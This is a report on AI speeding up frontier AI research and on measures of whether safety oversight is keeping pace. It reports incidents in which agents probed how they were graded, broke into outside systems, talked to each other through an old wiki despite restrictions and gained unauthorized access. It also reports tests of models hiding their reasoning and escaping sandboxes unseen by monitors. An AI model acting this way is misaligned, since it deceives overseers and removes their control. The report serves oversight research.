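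He can also rule out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Under that bottleneck, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code, even if coding became instant. Eight times as much code means either that the bottleneck is looser or that many of the new lines don't do the same job as the old ones.

The second possibility is the main weakness of his estimate, because AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's rough middle figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output to about 2.1 times. His colleague Nate Rush suggests that half the remaining code might also have very little value, in which case the argument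 for a doubling fails.

Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem to be much wordier than the ones they replaced. This argument handles wordiness well but is weaker on low-value code, since people write more of that as it gets easier to produce. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times for researchers and considers a gain above 2 probable.

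The table applies the rules above to these claims to give rough estimates of overall progress. It uses Kwa's square root for code and Greenblatt's power of 0.55 for research, and assumes that half of all progress normally comes from better methods.

| Claim | Speed of researchers | Speed of improvement in methods | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the code | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Researchers twice as productive | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
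| Eight times the code | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Four times as productive (March survey) | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Twelve times as productive (autumn reports) | 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Each step is a guess, and the errors compound across steps. Still, the table shows how Anthropic could report eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 and say in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

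Critics found the June figures much less significant than Anthropic did. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that AI writing more code was a sign of a helpful technology, not "a great leap." Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, had complained that the big companies were joining a "hype train." Anthropic had published its account days after filing confidentially to go public, so it had a reason to make its technology look powerful.

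Giansiracusa was right about the code figures, which show that AI helps a great deal but not how much it speeds up progress. The suspicion of hype is harder to reconcile with later evidence. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and METR, which had access to the private data, concluded that the company had understated the acceleration.

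### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, but its access to Anthropic's systems had some limits.

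The main estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, but that judgment covers only well-specified tasks.

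This seems to conflict with Anthropic's conclusion in September that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump. Part of the conflict arises because a straight line fitted across a jump is steeper than the trend on either side. For example, if the underlying pace stayed at 13.6 points a year and a 5.8-point jump came halfway through the year, a line fitted to models spread evenly over that year would rise by about 22 points, or 1.6 times the underlying pace.

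That is close to the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published before METR finished. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support the case for a single step, but argues that the scores of newer internal models, which raise the estimate to 1.9, no longer fit that explanation. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, so his argument depends on whether the latest scores continue to diverge from the old trend line. Few people outside Anthropic and METR can check this in any detail.

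When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Earlier Anthropic models might have been better than their recorded scores, which would make the later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the trend for its models alone would be more trustworthy.

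### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. That was the most obvious alternative to AI doing the research, especially after speculation that Mythos Preview had simply come from a larger training run. But a company whose total training computation grows at the usual rate could still speed up by moving computation to kinds of training that bring larger gains.

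METR guessed that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

The 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the extra is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. Without AI's share, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast.

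| Current pace compared with the old one | Pace without AI's 80% of the extra | How much faster AI makes progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 times |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

So Anthropic could have been right that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even if its overall pace had doubled. But the calculation assumes that people working without AI would have kept up at least the old pace. If they would have slowed down, AI's contribution is larger than the table shows.

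The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed on how close AI had come to doubling the speed of the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not made its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, and that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." But Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

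METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

### A rival explanation

Anthropic might instead have gone through a change that OpenAI went through earlier. After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread of short posts. In nostalgebraist's view, the industry's rough doubling of pace in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

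Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning doubled OpenAI's pace, it could also have doubled Anthropic's a year later, so each company would have sped up once. If AI research assistance had doubled the pace again, the frontier might be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of this.

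The ratio of 1.4 for all developers also fits this explanation. The earlier period in that comparison would already include OpenAI's faster pace, which would make the measured speedup after October 2025 smaller. The timing fits too, since the acceleration began before most of the growth in Anthropic's code output.

METR's account allows for some of this, since METR says that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. But if those factors raised the pace at first and AI now keeps it high, the early boost must have faded while AI's contribution grew. That explanation requires two causes, rather than the one nostalgebraist proposes. The shift between them could well have happened, because the early, rapid expansion of reinforcement learning can't last and AI agents were becoming more useful at the same time.

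The best test would be OpenAI's progress in 2026. If AI research assistance is powerful enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI, which also uses it heavily, should have sped up a second time. If only Anthropic sped up, a delayed gain from reinforcement learning becomes a more likely explanation. The public data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist admits. Even a delayed gain wouldn't show that AI is contributing little now.

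### What Anthropic redacted

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

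Outsiders can compare METR's estimate of 1.9 with Anthropic's published scores and Epoch's public index, but they have no similar check on the 80% figure because, as Cotra notes, METR's reasons for it are redacted. According to Mowshowitz, the analysis of what might slow Anthropic down is also redacted.

Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is reasonable, since details of which methods worked would help its competitors. Whatever its motive, the redactions also spare the company public scrutiny of a sensitive claim. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, and even people with full access disagreed. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

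Chan and Huamani describe METR's other reasons for caution. The acceleration might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, not to messier work. If so, the research as a whole could have sped up by less than the index suggests.

The assessment is worth taking seriously partly because it went against what many people had expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz. Investigators are more persuasive when private data changes their minds than when it confirms what they already believed, though they can still misread it.

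### OpenAI's figures

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research department was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to figures OpenAI published and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026). Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers worked. The median researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

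*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes agents as doing three days' work for each day by a human researcher. This ratio measures how much AI labor goes into the research and gives little indication of what the research produces. OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as an agent workday, so a researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours has produced three agent workdays, even if all four got stuck. The count also includes agents that other agents started.

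The growth is still informative, since researchers would probably not keep so many agents running if the results were useless. The agents had also moved beyond writing code to running experiments, analyzing results and monitoring. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern and aims to have a fully automated AI researcher in 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers more of the process. Besides agent use and its cost relative to human labor, it examines how researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run, and how the company's models score on an internal version of the ECI. The index is the most useful of these measures for attribution. If agent use rises sharply while the index keeps rising at its old rate, the agents may be doing a lot of work that has little effect on progress, or they may be offsetting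 a slowdown elsewhere. If the index also starts rising faster, OpenAI would still have to separate the agents' effect from those of computation and staff, as METR tried to do at Anthropic.

### Could the speedup feed on itself?

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She uses the doubling in the pace of progress to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be. Better methods are only part of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

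Testing new methods also takes computation. If labor and computation matter equally, the gain in labor must be the square of the gain in methods, or a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra then raises her estimate to a factor of about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Staff at Anthropic report a similar gain, a factor of 12.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation assumes that AI caused nearly all of the doubling. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.6, as METR's estimate simply read suggests, methods have to improve about 2.2 times as fast and labor has to speed up by a factor of about 5, before any allowance for harder problems. If nostalgebraist is right, the required speedup could be much smaller. The calculation shows what METR's attribution would imply, but the staff reports are too unreliable to confirm that attribution.

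Even a large speedup in labor doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. A more capable model supplies more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. The loop accelerates only if the links are together strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of each new improvement.

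Davidson thinks METR's results are more informative about the first link than the second, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large increase in useful labor. Anthropic reached a doubling without running short of computation for experiments, which is evidence against the view that such a shortage would prevent any large speedup. The shortage could still come later, which Davidson always thought more plausible. Some methods may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs no matter how quickly they had new ideas.

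On the third link, Davidson's argument applies even if AI's share is much smaller than 80%. If extra research labor didn't cause the recent speedup, the same effort must be producing more progress than it used to, perhaps because of reinforcement learning. That would also make the loop stronger once AI takes over the research. He concludes that full automation of AI research is probably closer than he had thought, but he changes his mind less about what would happen afterward.

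*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they were seeing "signs of life" there.

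## What would show that safety work is falling behind?

Faster AI research could speed up safety work as much as it speeds up capabilities, so a rising capability index doesn't by itself show that safety is falling behind. There is no safety index comparable to Epoch's capability index or METR's time horizon, so developers and evaluators rely on indirect signals, such as how long a company takes to notice that its agents have broken into someone else's computers. Several of these signals got worse in 2026, though each could have worsened for reasons other than neglected safety work.

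### Why safety has no index

One success is enough to show that a model can do something. Safety work mostly aims to prevent behavior, and showing that a model will not do something takes far more evidence. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence (the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs). A company that ran the model a million times a day could then have up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take three million clean runs, all resembling real use.

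Combining many tests into one score works less well for safety than for capability. A capability index makes sense because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Safety involves separate behaviors, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon, reporting honestly on a failed experiment and staying inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach), and a model could improve at one while getting worse at another. A single serious failure can also matter more than a good average. The same model can be safe at one company and dangerous at another, because safety depends partly on the monitors, security and staff around it.

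Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models behave better or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

Scores on some safety benchmarks also rise whenever models get smarter. A test of whether a model gives true answers to medical questions is partly a test of medical knowledge, so a larger model will score higher even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. A model can get better at exam questions about ethics without becoming more likely to act on the answers.

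Evaluators can separate the two effects by comparing a model's safety score with the score predicted by its general capability. Suppose that, across many models, scores on a safety test rise by 1.5 points for each point on a capability index. A new model is 10 index points ahead of its predecessor and scores 16 points higher on the safety test. Capability predicts 15 of those points, which leaves one point that might come from safety work. The 15 points may still help users, but they are weak evidence that safety is keeping up, because the same rise in capability also makes failures more dangerous.

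### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether people still oversee AI research well enough as AI does more of it. They define people as having oversight to the extent that they understand the research process and use that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight the research needs, and the oversight gap is the part of that amount that nobody carries out.

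Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools a company has. A company with plenty of capacity can still have a large gap if it skips reviews to save money or time.

A hypothetical team finishes 100 pieces of work a week. Each needs an hour of review, but the team does only 80 hours of review, leaving a gap of 20 hours. With AI agents, the team finishes 400 pieces a week. The researchers spend twice as long on review, and AI tools let them check twice as much per hour, so they now do the equivalent of 320 hours at the original pace. Oversight has quadrupled, but so has the gap, to 80 hours. If the agents also made fewer mistakes, so that each piece needed only 48 minutes of review at the original pace, the gap would disappear.

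Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It can give researchers more time for review, and agents, unlike most people, leave detailed logs of their work. A company can also watch an agent continuously, which employees would not accept. But agents produce more work than people can read, their results may be harder to understand, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. If AI also speeds up progress, each decision about what to train next matters more. Chan and colleagues add that researchers could use the time they save to make models more capable.

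Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking this. Six bear most directly on whether safety research and review are keeping up, and the table includes their ratings of how feasible each metric would be and how sensitive the results are for a company.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluations | Whether models improve faster at capabilities research than at safety research | High | Low |
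| Staff surveys | Whether AI helps capabilities teams more than safety teams | High | Low |
| Randomized trials | Whether people working with AI still do better than AI alone, on each kind of research | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Headcount by team | Whether enough people remain to review the work | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Use of computation | Which research activities get the computing power | Moderate to high | High |
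| Reviews of past defects | How many errors in AI-written work got past review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

Surveys are more useful for comparing teams than for measuring a speedup. If everyone at a company overestimates the benefit of AI by the same factor, the ratio between teams' figures is still right. The comparison fails only if some teams overestimate more than others, which could happen if pretraining staff see quick results and alignment staff don't. Separate evaluations avoid this problem, but existing ones mostly test software engineering, and researchers would have to write many more tasks that resemble safety research.

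Reviews of past defects come closest to measuring how far safety work has fallen behind. The company takes a random sample of AI-written code, data analyses and training logs, and records which ones people reviewed, what errors turned up later and how long they took to find. If errors become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the work needs more oversight than it used to. Errors are fairly easy to identify in code, where people can usually agree on what a bug is, but much harder in research conclusions.

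Headcount is harder to interpret. Companies might cut researchers because AI can do their work, which would leave fewer people to review the AI's output. Or they might hire more, because people become more valuable while a few essential tasks still need them. Chan and colleagues also warn that automating the last task people do, such as setting the direction of research, could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

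None of the 14 comes with a level at which a company should act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes this criticism, which also applies to the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own automation.

### Safety cases that depend on what models can't do

A developer can argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe because it isn't able to, because it wouldn't try, or because someone would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses all three arguments to assess the risk from misalignment. It first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It later claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

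Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model could cause a disaster unnoticed, a 10% chance that it would try, and a 20% chance that safeguards would fail. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1%. If a later model certainly has the ability, the risk rises to 2%, twenty times as high, even though the model's values and the safeguards are as good as before. In practice the increase could be larger, because a model that is better at hiding its actions can also hide bad intentions from testers and get past monitors more often.

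Safety work may be falling behind if a developer's case for low risk depends heavily on its models' limited capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. But their best guess was that this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

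Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so this was a fairly light review. Anthropic also had the right to veto it, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A closer look at the safeguards might have been more or less reassuring.

Evaluators are finding it harder to establish what models can't do. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were too easy to provide one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. That judgment depends on a few observed weaknesses, which a later model may not have. In November,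 METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. The danger may have grown, or the company may have learned more about a danger that already existed. Relying on a model's inability to cause harm isn't a failure either, since that is the simplest argument while it remains true. It becomes a problem if the developer can no longer make that argument and the other two arguments aren't yet strong enough to replace it.

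### Reasoning that people can no longer rely on reading

Developers use a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks how well this and other kinds of monitoring work. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical paper behind that finding (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that some are weakening faster than they expected when AISI first warned about this in May.

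One of these properties is how much a model needs to write down. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without showing their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had solved ones that would take about six minutes, according to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026). Newer models were also better at following instructions to leave specified things out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

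AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

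These results show what models can do when instructed. AISI has no figures for how often a model would hide its reasoning in normal use. A model may also write out less of its reasoning just because the problem is easy for it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If so, developers may become less able to monitor models' reasoning through ordinary progress, even if no one makes a mistake in safety work.

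Developers would still need a replacement for visible reasoning. AISI considers monitoring useful, but it doesn't think other methods are full substitutes yet, and it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Incidents, and how long they go unnoticed

Companies could also count the times their AI systems actually tried to get around human oversight. For each attempt, Chan and colleagues suggest recording what the system did, how severe it was, how someone found out, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

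In the best-known incident of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, list other incidents that surfaced later, in which OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious programs.

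The public learned about these events slowly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes within OpenAI to May and the attacks on other companies to July. OpenAI gave its first account at the end of July, and METR's investigation in August revealed that the events were much worse than that account implied. Yudkowsky and colleagues believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they have a strong view of what the incidents mean, but the dates don't depend on that view.

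Anthropic also had trouble finding incidents. On July 30, it described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them with an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. In August, staff found a fourth case, from January, while gathering files for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

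In all four cases, the same outside partner had built the test, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. This weakens the cases as evidence of bad intentions. They are better evidence of weak oversight, since nobody noticed the January case for about seven months. Anthropic's protections against misuse had the same weakness. According to the August blog post, the company disclosed that a gap in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

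A rising number of incidents is hard to interpret because the number found depends on how much work agents do, how often they misbehave and what share of cases someone catches. If agents do four times as much work, misbehave half as often, and their developer catches 50% of cases instead of 25%, the developer will find four times as many incidents, even though both the models' behavior and the monitoring have improved. Companies would need to publish how much work their agents did and how thoroughly they searched for incidents before outsiders could calculate a rate.

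Detection delays depend less on the volume of work and measure oversight more directly. But they are also biased, because an incident that nobody has found has no delay to record. When Anthropic searched more thoroughly and found the January case, its average delay went up. A company that starts searching properly may therefore appear worse in the short term than one that doesn't. The delay for new incidents is a better guide once a search has been running for a while.

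People also disagree about what kind of failure these incidents represent. Kapoor and Narayanan place themselves between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Many companies responded to sandbox escapes by building stronger sandboxes. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that stronger sandboxes aren't enough, because the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with the models' capabilities.

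AI abilities can delay the safety work that is supposed to measure them, as happened on a small scale at AISI. During one of the institute's own tests, AI agents acted against real people outside the limits of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, then introduced monitoring during tests and tighter limits on internet access. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume.

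### Researchers who don't understand the research

Oversight depends on people understanding what AI has written, and some say they no longer do. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic reported in August that Claude leads 26% of its research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. A person can supervise and approve a result without understanding how it was produced.

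Bodkin and colleagues compared how people reviewed code in open-source AI projects in the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, and in the three quarters ending in June 2026. Review itself held up fairly well. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, the same share as in 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but that difference vanished when the researchers weighted each contributor equally.

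However, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its 2024 level for changes that used AI and to 46% for the rest. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, usually with automated tools, the share of changes that anyone reviewed fell from about half to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

The fall in comments per line may be mostly due to the growth in code. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in 2026, or about 2.8 times as much. If reviewers wrote exactly as many comments as before, the number per line would fall to about 35% of its old level, close to the observed figure. The two measurements cover somewhat different sets of changes, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests reviewers may be working as hard as ever on far more code. Whether that widens the oversight gap depends on how much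 of the additional code needs checking, and AI tends to use more lines than people do.

Frontier companies may also be quite different from open-source projects. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test directly how well people there understand their own work. An independent auditor picks a piece of research to study, such as a completed experiment or a change to the way a model is trained. The people responsible then get short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defense, where they have to explain the work without using AI to come up with the answers.

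The required depth of understanding depends on the topic. At least one person must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its main decisions. The team must know the results well and have evidence that it considered them carefully. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. If the team fails to meet these requirements, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

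Auditors can check only a sample of a company's research. If a share f of that research would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only 5% would fail, they still have a 58% chance. One failure could therefore mean either a serious loss of understanding or a few weak spots, so auditors would have to look at how many teams fail and whether that number grows.

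No frontier company has tried the idea. Teams could cram before the meeting, and auditors who depend on a company for money or access might be reluctant to fail anyone. A team that understands its work can still miss a subtle error. Even so, an audit would measure something the other signals only suggest, and it has a definite consequence. The counterargument is that people don't need to understand work that AI can check reliably. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that AI review is good enough for this.

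### How companies divide their computing power

Safety experiments compete with a company's other work for computing power. If safety's share shrinks while models get more capable, the company may be neglecting safety. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how a company divides its computing power among activities such as pretraining, post-training, evaluation and running agents internally. Their categories don't separate safety from capabilities, so a company would have to label its experiments more finely to measure safety's share.

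They rate this information as highly sensitive, and many companies stopped publishing even the total computation used for pretraining in 2024. Evaluators with inside access, such as METR at Anthropic, can see more of it. The split is currently almost useless as a public signal because there are no comparable figures to follow.

Even a full breakdown would need careful interpretation. If a company uses 10 of its 100 units of computing power for safety, and two years later uses 30 of 600, safety's share has fallen from 10% to 5% but the amount has tripled. Which number matters depends on the type of safety work. Monitoring has to grow with the number of agents, so its share is informative. Interpretability research on one model may not need more computing power just because the company has more customers. Some work also fits both categories, since training a model to follow instructions makes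 it both safer and easier to sell.

A change in a company's plans can be easier to see than the share of its resources spent on safety. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety. This is some evidence that the companies will give up progress on capabilities when they see a problem, but it also shows that their protections had fallen behind the problems.

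### Evidence that safety work is keeping up

The newest models do much better on some alignment tests. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 five months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Gains in general capability can't easily explain this improvement, since they should make escape easier. AISI also found that Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, which is mildly encouraging.

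The main doubt is whether the model behaves this way when it doesn't suspect a test. In another of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. It might have behaved just as well without that suspicion, but this can't be established from a test in which it almost always had it. Incident rates from real use would be better evidence, but they take longer to collect.

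AI is also doing a growing amount of safety work. AI agents have outperformed researchers on one well-defined alignment problem and matched the best outside testers at finding holes in Anthropic's filters. In the search for incidents at Anthropic, a first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken a person working full time more than 75 years.

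In all three tasks, it is fairly clear what counts as success. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety will be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure, particularly if models try to hide misbehavior. They also point out that good results could lead a company to take more risks because it believes safety is going well. The strongest evidence that safety was keeping up would be a steady fall in serious incidents per hour of agent work at a company that was searching harder for them than before, but nobody has published figures that track this over time.

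### Who can see the signals

Most of the useful measurements are inside the companies, but outside evaluators have begun to get access to some of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. The public doesn't necessarily see the evidence that evaluators see, though. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November was heavily redacted.

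Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only a verdict. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists with no stake in AI companies could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators had done a good job. In her view, companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify, so producing more evidence should come first.

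For each signal, the table gives the result that would be hardest to explain by anything other than safety work falling behind. This usually means ruling out growth in the amount of AI work or in the effort to find problems.

| Signal | Reading that would cause alarm | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases based on inability | Tests can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and its safeguards and alignment aren't convincing without that | The developer and evaluators who read the full case; the public sees a redacted version |
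| Visible reasoning and monitoring | Monitors miss a growing share of bad behavior even after developers improve them | Developers and institutes that test models before release |
| Incidents | Serious incidents become more common per hour of agent work, at a constant level of searching | The developer, if it keeps complete logs |
| Delay in finding incidents | New incidents still go unnoticed for months after the developer has improved its search | The developer and investigators with access to its logs; victims may notice first |
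| Human understanding | Several randomly chosen teams can't explain work that they approved | Auditors inside the company; outsiders can follow code review only in open-source projects |
| Defects in AI-written work | More serious errors get past the same amount of review | The developer |
| Speed of safety research | AI helps capabilities teams more than safety teams for several quarters, in both surveys and tests | The developer and evaluators with access to its staff |
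| Computing power | Spending on monitoring and safety experiments stays flat while the number and ability of agents grow | The developer and auditors with access to its records |

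## How wrong or how late can these measurements be?

Even an evaluator with full access to a company's data would need about five months to be confident that the pace of progress had doubled. By then, the models would have made as much progress as they used to make in ten months. The scores can also be wrong in either direction. A test that is too easy or badly set up makes a model look weaker than it is, while cheating and leaked answers make it look stronger. The models that outsiders can test are also often weaker than the ones a company's staff already use.

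### How long a doubling can stay hidden

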